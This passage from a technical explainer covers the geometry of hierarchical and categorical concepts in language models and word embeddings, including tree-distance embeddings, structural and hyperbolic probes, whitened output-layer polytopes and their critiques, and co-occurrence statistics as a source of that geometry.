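For "animal" and its three children, we can give "animal" a weight of −3 and each child a weight of 1. With tree distances, the three pairs that include "animal" contribute −3 × 1 each, and the three pairs of children contribute 1 × 4 each. Counting each pair in both orders, the total is 2 × (−9 + 12) = 6, which is positive, so the tree distances fail the test. If we replace each distance with its square root, the squared distances become 1 and 2 and the total is 2 × (−9 + 6) = −6, so these weights no longer rule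 out the arrangement.

A table of similarities s(i, j) can be written as dot products between vectors if and only if the sum of cᵢ cⱼ s(i, j) is never negative for any choice of real weights cᵢ. Schoenberg showed that the similarity exp(−βD²) meets this condition for every positive β exactly when the distance D is Euclidean. The square root of tree distance is Euclidean, so a similarity that decays exponentially with tree distance can always be written as dot products between vectors.

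We can also construct the vectors directly. Let r = exp(−β), start with any unit vector for the root, and set

child = r × parent + √(1 − r²) × a new perpendicular unit vector.

Every vector has length 1, and two concepts m links apart in the tree have cosine rᵐ, which equals exp(−βm) with β = −ln r. A parent and child therefore have cosine r, and two siblings have cosine r².

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use a similarity of this kind, 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × tree distance), which they fitted to statistics of how often words occur together. Scaled to unit vectors, it gives the following values:

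| Steps apart | Cosine | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 1.41 |

No two vectors in this arrangement are more than √2 apart, so concepts three or more steps apart are almost equidistant. At three steps, the predicted cosine is about as large as the random variation in 2,048 dimensions. With an exponential similarity, distances therefore behave like tree distances between nearby concepts and like the discrete metric between distant ones.

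Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each word or word piece that might come next. They whitened the vectors, which equalises the variance in all directions, and took up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each of many WordNet concepts. For each tree, they compared the vectors' main axes of variation with the predicted ones, in which the broadest division, such as plants against animals, comes before finer ones, such as birds against fish. Gemma's axes matched the prediction clearly better than the axes obtained after shuffling the words among the vectors.

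The shuffled comparison makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not test the exponential against other distances. Nava and Wyart's theorem gives the same order of leading divisions for any positive similarity that decreases with tree distance, so their result supports a hierarchical arrangement more strongly than it supports any particular formula.

### The structural probe

A network may store a tree in only some of its dimensions and use the rest for other information, so tree distances might not be visible in the raw activations. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, therefore look for a linear map B after which squared distances match tree distances:

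‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ tree distance between words i and j,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations at the two words. They fit B by minimising the average absolute difference between the two sides.

Their trees describe the grammar of individual sentences, not the meanings of words. In "the old dog barked", "the" and "old" attach to "dog", which attaches to "barked", so "old" and "barked" are two steps apart. The probe shows that activations can reproduce tree distances, but a network that does this for grammar may not do it for a tree of animals.

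The probe worked well in BERT, an early language model from Google. At layer 16 of the larger version, it recovered 81.7% of the links in English sentences held out from training, and its distances had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the true distances. Linking each word to the next would recover 48.9%. The best baseline, which passed word vectors through an untrained network, recovered 59.8%. Maps into 64 or 128 dimensions did as well as larger ones.

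Hewitt and Manning noticed that squared distances consistently worked better than plain ones but did not know why. Coenen and colleagues proposed the perpendicular-step construction as an explanation, but found that BERT's activations do not fit it exactly. After the linear map, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, while an exact fit would give 1 for every relation.

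A learned map is a weak test if it has too much freedom, as with the four seasons. In 2,048 dimensions, a linear map can usually fit the activations for 100 animal names to a tree even when the names are placed on the tree at random, so we would learn nothing from a perfect fit until we tried the map on other animals. Hewitt and Manning's result is much stronger because a single map had to work for all sentences, including ones not used to fit it, and because the same method did poorly on the baselines.

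Researchers now apply the probe, usually with 64 dimensions, to larger language models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) measures how the distance between two words changes with the grammatical construction. It reports average distances of about 2 to 3 in the reference construction and differences of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 in the others. These differences are smaller than one step in a tree, so the probe's distances vary in ways that a count of steps does not capture. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores each grammatical relation separately, because an overall percentage can hide relations that the probe recovers badly.

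### Hyperbolic distance

Hyperbolic space is curved so that the room available grows exponentially with distance from any point, just as the number of concepts in a branching tree grows exponentially with depth. One model of it, the Poincaré ball, consists of the points inside a ball of radius 1, with the distance

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²))).

The denominator shrinks near the edge, so distances there become very large. The distance from the centre is 1.10 at a point halfway to the edge, 2.94 at radius 0.9 and 5.29 at radius 0.99.

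Suppose we put "animal" at the centre and its three children around it at equal distances and angles of 120°. In a tree, the children are twice as far from each other as from "animal". On a flat plane, they are always 1.73 times as far. In the hyperbolic plane, this ratio depends on their distance from "animal": it is 1.79 at distance 1, 1.94 at distance 5 and 1.97 at distance 10. The ratio approaches 2 as the distance grows but never reaches it, because the midpoint proof also applies in hyperbolic space. The hyperbolic plane therefore reproduces the tree's distances only approximately, but it does so in two dimensions.

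The main attraction of hyperbolic space is that it can represent trees in fewer dimensions. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which a two-dimensional hyperbolic model represented WordNet's nouns better than a 200-dimensional Euclidean model. But Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, point to evidence that Euclidean models with many dimensions can compete on such trees. Language models already have thousands of dimensions, so using fewer matters less for them.

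*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) compared Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry on the same sentences. It gave the structural probe a hyperbolic distance, limited the probe to 64 dimensions and again matched squared distances to tree distances. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) compared several other distances in six languages, calculating them by replacing the probe's dot product with other similarity functions, called kernels. The Gaussian kernel decays exponentially with squared distance, so if squared distance matched tree distance, the kernel would decay exponentially with tree distance, as in the form Nava and Wyart use. The polynomial kernel allows products of several coordinates.

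| Model and language | Distance | Links recovered | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, English | Euclidean | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-base, English | Hyperbolic | 83.7% | 0.88 |
| Multilingual BERT, English | Euclidean | 58.0% | 0.74 |
| Multilingual BERT, English | Polynomial kernel | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| Multilingual BERT, English | Gaussian kernel | 62.8% | 0.72 |
| Multilingual BERT, Tamil | Euclidean | 48.5% | 0.51 |
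| Multilingual BERT, Tamil | Polynomial kernel | 54.4% | 0.58 |
| Multilingual BERT, Tamil | Gaussian kernel | 57.0% | 0.54 |

The BERT-base and multilingual figures come from different datasets and layers, so only the rows for the same model and language are comparable.

The hyperbolic probe's advantage does not seem to come from extra flexibility alone, since it did no better than the Euclidean probe on baselines without grammatical information. As Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature towards zero, the scores fell to the Euclidean ones. Squared Euclidean distances can reproduce any tree exactly given enough dimensions, contrary to their suggestion that Euclidean probes cannot model trees properly. Sixty-four dimensions are enough for any single sentence of up to 65 words. The hyperbolic probe may just use limited dimensions better or be less sensitive to noise, and its advantage was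 largest when the probe had few dimensions.

White and colleagues' results show that the best distance also depends on the score. The Gaussian kernel recovered the most links in all six languages but had the best rank correlation in only two. Its distances level off, so it separates neighbouring words from the rest but distinguishes poorly between distant and very distant words. Both comparisons concern grammar in models from the BERT family, so we can't assume the same distance would be best for categories in a current language model.

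For categories, the evidence for hyperbolic geometry is weaker. Kim and colleagues examined seven published image-text models trained with hyperbolic distances. General concepts were supposed to lie near the centre and specific ones farther out. In all seven models, the points lay so close to the centre that the curvature stretched distances by at most 2.2%, which makes the space almost flat. For pairs of concepts at the same level of a hierarchy, the angle between their vectors helped predict their tree distance, but the difference in the vectors' lengths added nothing detectable. Small effects remain possible, because a separate test of whether specific concepts lie farther out than their own parents could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 13.5 percentage points.

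We can also test whether distances fit a tree without choosing the tree in advance. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, using Gromov hyperbolicity. Any four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split we add the distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. Half the difference between them therefore measures the departure from a tree, and Yang and colleagues divide it by the largest distance in the set.

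The medians they report for ten language models are hard to interpret because the stated formula could not have produced them. With Euclidean distances, the measure cannot exceed about 0.293, the value for the corners of a square, but these medians run from 0.31 to 0.996. A more basic problem for categories is that a low value may mean either a hierarchy or no structure at all. If four points are equally far apart, all three sums are equal and the measure is 0, so a regular simplex counts as a perfect tree. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions would average less than 0.01.

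### What equidistance leaves out

Distances are the same in both directions, so we cannot use the distance between "spaniel" and "dog" to determine which concept is more general. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the structural probe likewise recovers trees without directions or labels, which a later method, the Polar Probe, adds. Hewitt and Manning recovered some of the direction with a separate probe in which a vector's squared length represents the word's depth in the tree. In layer 16 of the larger BERT, this probe correctly identified the top word in 90.1% of sentences.

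Anabalón and colleagues encoded the hierarchy of WordNet nouns as positions in space and time. They gave each noun two coordinates for space and one for time, as in special relativity, and placed it later than its ancestors by more than the distance between them in space. After choosing a single hierarchy for each noun, they reproduced the hierarchy for all 82,115 nouns without error. Because they designed this arrangement themselves, the result shows that three coordinates can represent such a hierarchy, but not how language models store one.

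Equal distances do not distinguish any category from any other. Suppose seven animals sit at the corners of a regular simplex. We can rearrange their names in 7! = 5,040 ways, counting the original, without changing the distance between any two named animals, so we cannot tell from the distances which point is "dog". If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, there are only 14 such rearrangements, because the week can start at any of the seven points and run in either direction. Once we know which points are Monday and Tuesday, we can work out the other five from the distances, whereas knowing two of the animals on the simplex still leaves 120 ways to name the rest.

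Distances in a tree only partly identify its concepts. Swapping the two branches below any concept leaves all tree distances unchanged, so a tree of 15 concepts with two branches at each split has 2⁷ = 128 arrangements with the same distances. If all 15 concepts were equally far apart, there would be about 1.3 trillion. If every pair were a different distance apart, there would be only one, and the distances would identify every concept. Unequal distances therefore help to identify concepts, even when they look like small deviations from a regular simplex.

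A point in a regular simplex can only get its identity from its connections to the rest of the network. A point represents "dog" because inputs about dogs activate it and later layers use it to produce answers about dogs. If we swap the vectors for "dog" and "cat" wherever they occur at one layer and leave the later layers alone, the set of points and all the distances between them stay the same, but the network now answers questions about dogs as if they were about cats. If we also swap the weights through which later layers read the two vectors, the original behaviour returns.

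## Are categories stored as polytopes and hierarchies as right angles?

At a language model's output layer, every vector has a known effect on which words the model is likely to produce. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to define what it means for a model to represent a category. It concludes that "is an animal" is a vector with a definite length, that a set of categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish is a polytope (a flat-sided solid) with one corner per member, and that hierarchies appear as right angles. Critics then found the same shapes for nonsense categories and in untrained networks, so much of the debate is about which measurements can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

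### Angles at the output layer

From a text x, a language model computes a final activation λ(x). Its unembedding vectors γ(y) then determine the probability of each possible next word or word piece y:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The dot product λ(x) · γ(y) is the word's score, or logit. The difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them.

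These probabilities do not determine the angles between unembedding vectors. Suppose four words have the vectors (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the final activation is (1, 2). The scores are 4, 0, 0 and −4. If we halve the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and double the first coordinate of every activation, all scores stay the same, but the angle between (2, 1) and (2, −1) grows from 53° to 90°. Any invertible linear map of the unembedding vectors also preserves the scores if we compensate for it in the activations. Subtracting one fixed vector from all the unembedding vectors preserves the probabilities too, because it changes every score by the same amount. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that training does not fix the Euclidean inner product. Unrelated concepts nevertheless tend to be almost perpendicular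 under that inner product in models like LLaMA-2.

Park and colleagues choose the coordinates by looking at meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and sex are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are all words. A causal inner product is one for which causally separable concepts have perpendicular directions. They estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

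g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the average unembedding vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix over the vocabulary. The new vectors have an average of zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between directions. Halving the first coordinate in the example was a whitening step, because the four vectors had variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

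### Giving a direction a length

Earlier work defined concept directions through pairs of words such as "man" and "woman". "Animal" has no such counterpart, so Park and colleagues define its direction by the effect of adding it to the final activation. This should make animal words more probable without changing the odds between one animal and another or the probabilities of any causally separable concept.

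Adding a vector ℓ to the activation changes the log odds between two words by ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). If the odds between "dog" and "cat" are to stay the same, both words must have the same dot product with ℓ. This applies to every pair of animals, and also to every pair of words that are not animals. All animals therefore share one dot product and all other words share a lower one, which a suitable choice of origin sets to 0. Park and colleagues then choose the length of the vector so that

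ℓ_animal · g(y) = ‖ℓ_animal‖² if y is an animal, and 0 if it is not.

For example, if ℓ_animal is (3, 0, 0, 0), every animal word has a first coordinate of 3 and every other word has a first coordinate of 0. The length of ℓ_animal is the same for every text, unlike the strength of an atomic feature, which varies between activations. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to meet the condition only approximately, with dot products that scatter around the two values by much less than the gap between them.

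### Polytopes and perpendicular differences

Once concept vectors have lengths, we can subtract them. The difference ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal is the direction that changes the concept from mammal to bird. Park and colleagues represent a category as the polytope whose corners are its members' vectors. This is a triangle for three members and usually a tetrahedron for four.

They also prove that the vectors form a simplex, though not necessarily a regular one, if the model can give the members any combination of probabilities. Suppose the vectors for mammal, bird and fish were all on one line. Moving along that line could not make fish more probable without also changing the odds between mammal and bird. The three vectors must therefore form a triangle.

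A polytope alone is weak evidence that a category is natural. Park and colleagues note that "dog", "sandwich" and "running" also form a polytope. Any small set of vectors forms a simplex unless one lies in the flat space through the others, which is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions.

Their result about hierarchies is more specific. Adding the animal vector must not change the odds between mammals and other animals, and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal is the direction that changes exactly those odds. The two must therefore be perpendicular:

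ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The following vectors have this property:

| Concept | Vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Mammal | (3, 4, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Bird | (3, 0, 4, 0) | 5 |
| Dog | (3, 4, 0, 12) | 13 |

The animal and mammal vectors have a cosine of 0.6, so they are not perpendicular. But the animal vector is perpendicular to the vector added to it to get the mammal vector, (0, 4, 0, 0), and to the difference between birds and mammals, (0, −4, 4, 0). Each step down the hierarchy is perpendicular to the step before it. The theorem also covers contrasts at two levels, so the difference between plants and animals is perpendicular to the difference between mammals and birds.

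*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders, builds on a slightly different form of this result, which it calls "conditional orthogonality". It requires concept vectors from different levels to be perpendicular but doesn't restrict the angles between vectors within a level. This agrees with the theorem only if the vector for "mammal" contains only what distinguishes mammals from other animals. Park and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods look for these differences, because the full vectors for animal, mammal and bird point in similar directions and are hard to separate.

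### More than 900 WordNet concepts

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 entries. They took every WordNet noun or verb category with at least 50 words in that vocabulary, counting all the words below it in the hierarchy and adding plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. This gave 593 noun and 364 verb categories. They estimated a vector for each using a form of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which the category's words all have nearly the same projection. Simply averaging the words' vectors gave more scattered results.

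The control repeated the analysis with the unembedding vectors shuffled among the words. This keeps the vectors, the whitening and the word lists, but removes any connection between a word's meaning and its vector.

| Measurement on nouns | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of words left out of the estimate (1 = full member) | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling categories, such as mammal and bird | Substantial | Near 0 |
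| Cosine between parent and child minus parent, using all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same cosine, with a separate 70% sample of words for each category | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

The results were similar for verbs in Gemma and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors but did not whiten them, the cosines between parents and child-minus-parent vectors were no longer close to 0. The right angles therefore depend on the choice of coordinates.

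They also calculated how adding the normalised vector for a contrast between two general categories affects the log odds. This should change the odds between those categories without changing the odds between two subcategories within one of them.

| General contrast | Change in log odds | Contrast within it | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
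| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, adding the vectors changes the log odds as the theory requires, but the effect varies between individual words. For mammals and reptiles, the standard deviation is 1.22, and a shift of that size in log odds more than triples the odds between two words. The table is also less independent of the geometry than an experiment on the model's behaviour would be. At the output layer, the change in log odds is just the dot product of the added vector and the difference between two word vectors. This change is the same for every text, and Park and colleagues calculated it on words they had also used to estimate the vectors.

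### Bleggs, rubes and random words

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening in a high-dimensional space makes almost any two vectors nearly perpendicular. They found the same polytopes and right angles for emotion words and for nonsense categories. They also found them for animals after replacing the trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

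Their simplest example is a made-up vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in six dimensions. They assume that whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular, and we can give each one length 1. We then call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". We also name three kinds of blegg, so that a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". These categories are meaningless, but we can still check whether they satisfy the theorem.

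Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c as the blegg vector, with a as the lant vector. The relation between parent and child then fails, because

(a + b + c) · (a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2.

The sum also violates the length condition, since its dot product with each blegg is 1 and its squared length is 3. The average (a + b + c)/3 satisfies it, because both numbers are 1/3. With the average,

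(a + b + c)/3 · (a − (a + b + c)/3) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The slip does not weaken the objection, because a made-up hierarchy still passes every test in the theorem. With averages, the blegg vector is also perpendicular to the difference between lants and nants, and so is the difference between bleggs and rubes. If we add "letter" as a parent of both groups, the step from letter to blegg is perpendicular to the step from blegg to lant. Strictly, the whitening formula centres the vectors first, which gives any two letters a cosine of −1/5 instead of 0, but all these relations still hold.

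Gemma's vocabulary is far too large for its word vectors to all be exactly perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, but whitening fixes how close to perpendicular they are on average. After whitening, the average squared dot product over all pairs of words equals the number of dimensions, and so does the average squared length of a word vector. A typical cosine is therefore about √2048/2048, or 0.022, the same as for random directions, whatever the model has learned. But the vocabulary has about 33 billion pairs, so related words can have much larger cosines without affecting the average.

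The same caution applies to other uses of the inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it to compare concepts across languages. It treats values near 0 as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable, and structured deviations from 0 as residual association. Values near 0 are the default after whitening, so the deviations are more informative.

Nonsense categories produce such clear pictures because each word helps determine the direction it is projected onto. Suppose we average the whitened vectors of 100 random words. Each vector has a length of about 45, and the average has a length of about 4.5. The 100 words project at about 4.5 onto the direction of the average, with a scatter of about 1, while other words project at about 0 with the same scatter. The 100 words therefore form a separate group in the plot even though they have nothing in common. A 101st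 word from the same nonsense category would project at about 0, so we can detect the artifact by leaving some words out of the estimate and checking where they project.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the critique, gives samples of the word lists. The nonsense categories came from ChatGPT and contained mostly concrete nouns, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". A commenter reports repeating the test with words drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. We would expect this because unrelated vectors largely cancel when averaged, while any component they share remains. The size of a category's polytope may therefore be more informative than its shape.

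The critics were also troubled that sadness and joy appeared perpendicular, since they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. Park replied that their plot did not contain a vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions. Sadness and joy therefore look more like siblings under a common parent, "emotion", than like opposites or unrelated concepts. He also found a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and sadness minus joy, but this is less informative because two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0.71.

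The critics report that, in an email exchange, Park's group said it did not expect a negative cosine here, because some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. The critics still worried about steering, which means adding a vector to change a model's output. If opposites are perpendicular, subtracting the sadness vector will not produce joy.

### How much the controls establish

Park pointed to two controls, both added after the original preprint, as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles. In one, he and his colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector moved far from 0. But random vectors would behave the same way. If a child c and a false parent p are perpendicular and equally long, p · (c − p) is negative and the cosine is −0.71. The control shows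 that some pairs of categories do not satisfy the relation, but it does not rule out the critics' explanation, which depends on the child's words being a subset of the parent's.

Park and colleagues acknowledge the effect of subsets and derive it for random vectors in an appendix. A version of it holds for any vectors when categories are represented by averages. If each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and a parent's words are divided among its children, then the dot product of the parent with child minus parent averages exactly 0 over the children, weighted by their size, so only the variation between children can be informative.

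Their other control therefore estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines were then around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors and stayed near 0 for the real ones. The sampling itself produces the −0.2. For averages of random vectors, it gives about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 if the parent has four times as many. Real categories avoid the effect because different samples of animal words give nearly the same animal vector.

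The right angles in this test reflect real structure, but they add little to the result for words left out of the estimate. If new mammal words project onto the animal vector as strongly as other animal words do, the average mammal word does too, and the difference between the mammal and animal vectors is then perpendicular to the animal vector. The right angle is therefore another way of saying that a mammal is as much an animal as any other animal is. Both results show that the output layer groups words by category in a way that extends to new words, which neither whitening nor high dimension could produce.

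The cosines between siblings are better evidence about hierarchy, because they followed WordNet in the real vectors and disappeared after shuffling. Park and colleagues predicted them because mammal and bird share the animal component, as in the four-coordinate example, where their dot product is 9. But this prediction conflicts with the exact form of their length condition, under which the mammal vector should have a dot product of 0 with every word that is not a mammal, and therefore with any average of bird words.

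In whitened coordinates, the dot product of two category vectors equals the covariance, across the vocabulary, between words' dot products with one vector and their dot products with the other. If every word met the length condition exactly, two categories with no words in common would have a cosine slightly below 0. A clearly positive cosine between "bird" and "mammal" means that words with a high dot product with the "bird" vector also tend to have a raised dot product with the "mammal" vector. The theory treats such departures from the length condition as noise, but they contain the information that birds are closer to mammals than to furniture.

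Nava and Wyart repeated the comparison between parents and children in 2026, again with a separate 70% of the words for each category. In Gemma-2B, the cosines were again close to 0, and shuffling the assignment of parents moved them well away from 0. Vectors built only from a formula for how often words occur together showed the same pattern, so the pattern need not reflect a special mechanism for hierarchies. Even without noise, those vectors were only approximately perpendicular. Nava and Wyart also found that Gemma's main axes divide broad categories before narrow ones, with and without whitening, so the hierarchy is visible in the original coordinates even though the right angles reported by Park and colleagues are not.

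### Tests inside the network

All of this concerns the output layer. Park and colleagues' argument depends on the formula that turns dot products into word probabilities, and their whitening step needs a fixed vector for every word. Inner layers have neither, and Park and colleagues call the geometry there an important open question. Their method also works only for concepts that are single vocabulary entries, which excludes most proper names.

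Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models. They used chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, and kept only the relations that the model answered correctly. For each depth and subject area, they approximated the model's computation from child to parent with a linear map, and inverted the map to obtain a vector for each parent. To classify a place such as Osaka, they chose the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the place's activation. They tested each map on branches of the hierarchy that they had not used to fit it. For locations, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

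They also tried to steer the models. In the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the vector for France from the activations at "Paris" and added the one for Germany. They counted the attempt as a success if Germany became more probable than France. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with a baseline that used the average activation of a parent's children as the parent's vector.

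| Subject area | Correct parent, linear map | Correct parent, average | Steering success, linear map | Steering success, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 41% | 67% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 47% | 65% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 35% | 57% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% | 18% |

Hierarchical relations are therefore readable in the middle layers, and changing them often changes the answer. Compared with the log odds calculated at the output layer, this is stronger evidence that the models use these relations. But the effect varies between models. On organisms familiar to all four models, steering succeeded 65% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B but only 12% in Qwen3 14B. The models also made errors that a clean hierarchy would rule out. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's activations correctly grouped dolphins with cetaceans but, one level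 up, grouped them with fish instead of mammals.

The averages did much worse than the linear maps, although Park and colleagues' vectors are similar to averages of word vectors. The output layer's simple geometry may therefore not carry over to inner layers, at least without some replacement for whitening. Sakata and colleagues did not compare their method with Park and colleagues' because the latter does not apply to inner layers, so we cannot tell from their success rates whether the right angles exist there.

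*HiPACE* (2026) intervened in Pythia-160m, a much smaller model. Adding a parent's direction to the activations raised the correct parent's score relative to the alternatives more than adding random directions did, and reversing the direction reversed the effect. But adding a child's direction produced the same median shift. This could mean that the directions were not specific to parent or child. We would also expect it if a child's vector contained its parent's. For example, adding (3, 4, 0, 0) for mammal moves an activation just as far along the animal axis as adding (3, 0, 0, 0) for animal. To distinguish these explanations, we would have to add the animal direction and check whether the odds between mammals and birds stay the same.

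## Where does the arrangement of discrete concepts come from?

Nava and Wyart reproduced the right angles at Gemma's output layer from word statistics alone, and much of a language model's geometry could come directly from such statistics. We can test this idea exactly in word embeddings, which are simpler than language models and give each word a single vector, by calculating from a table of word counts whether a set of words will form a tree, a circle or a regular simplex. A second explanation comes from image classifiers, where training on class labels can push all classes to equal distances from each other.

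### From word counts to coordinates

Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns its vectors from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from an earlier result about what such methods learn. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the probability of finding words i and j in the same short stretch of text. The following table compares that probability with chance:

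M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))).

An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they occur together three times as often, and −2 if they never do. Entries near 0 are close to the pointwise mutual information (PMI), log[P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j))].

An eigenvector of this table is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The learned vectors approximately use the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as coordinate axes. Word i has the coordinate √λ × φ(i) on the axis for an eigenvector φ with eigenvalue λ. If the embedding has enough dimensions for every axis and no eigenvalue is negative, the dot product of two word vectors equals their entry in the table. An embedding with fewer dimensions leaves out the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

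### Four words, three shapes

Suppose a table lists the similarities between four words. Each word has a similarity of 1 to itself, and every other entry is 0.5 or 0.1. An entry of 0.5 means that two words occur together about 1.67 times as often as chance predicts, and an entry of 0.1 means about 1.11 times as often.

| Similarities between different words | Eigenvalues | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs: 0.5 within a pair, 0.1 across | 1.7, 1.3, 0.5, 0.5 | Two branches |
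| Cycle: 0.5 for neighbours, 0.1 for opposites | 2.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Circle |
| All equal: 0.1 | 1.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | Regular simplex |

For the pairs, take "dog" and "cat", and "oak" and "pine". The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) has the eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.7 and gives all four words the same coordinate. The next one, (1, 1, −1, −1), has the eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3 and separates animals from trees. The last two, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), separate the words within each pair. After we scale the eigenvectors to length 1, the coordinates are:

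- dog: (0.65, 0.57, 0.5, 0)
- cat: (0.65, 0.57, −0.5, 0)
- oak: (0.65, −0.57, 0, 0.5)
- pine: (0.65, −0.57, 0, −0.5)

A two-dimensional embedding would keep only the first two coordinates, so "dog" and "cat" would coincide while animals and trees stayed apart.

In the cycle of four seasons, spring is next to summer and winter and opposite autumn. The two eigenvalues of 0.9 belong to the eigenvectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrast spring with autumn and summer with winter. Together, these eigenvectors place the seasons 90° apart on a circle. The smallest eigenvalue, 0.1, belongs to (1, −1, 1, −1), which moves spring and autumn slightly above the plane of the circle and summer and winter slightly below it.

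If four surnames have unit-length vectors and every pair has a similarity of 0.1, the points form a regular tetrahedron with edges of length √(2 − 2 × 0.1) ≈ 1.34. Apart from the eigenvalue for the axis that all four share, the eigenvalues are equal, so no direction in the tetrahedron is more important than another. A plot of its two main axes would therefore show an arbitrary view that small fluctuations in the counts could change.

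If the surnames had no tendency to occur together, every pair would have a similarity of 0 and the result would still be a regular simplex. A simplex can therefore arise without a training pressure that keeps the categories apart, if the text contains no statistical relations that would bring some pairs closer than others.

The shapes depend on the symmetry of the table, meaning the ways of renaming the words that leave all its entries unchanged. For example, swapping "dog" and "cat" leaves the entries unchanged, so the geometry must also look the same after the swap. All 24 rearrangements of the surnames leave the entries unchanged, but only eight rearrangements of the animals and trees do.

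The seasons also have eight symmetries, the same ones as the animals and trees, because we can treat opposite seasons as pairs. Both tables therefore have the same kinds of eigenvectors, but the eigenvalues come in a different order. "Dog" and "cat" are more similar than words from different pairs, so the contrast between pairs comes first. Spring and autumn are less similar than neighbouring seasons, so the contrasts within pairs come first. This coincidence does not extend to larger sets, where hierarchies and cycles have different symmetries.

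### Yes-or-no attributes and parallelograms

Words can also be related through attributes that combine freely, such as gender and royal status. In many word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this with a model in which each word is a list of binary attributes, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others.

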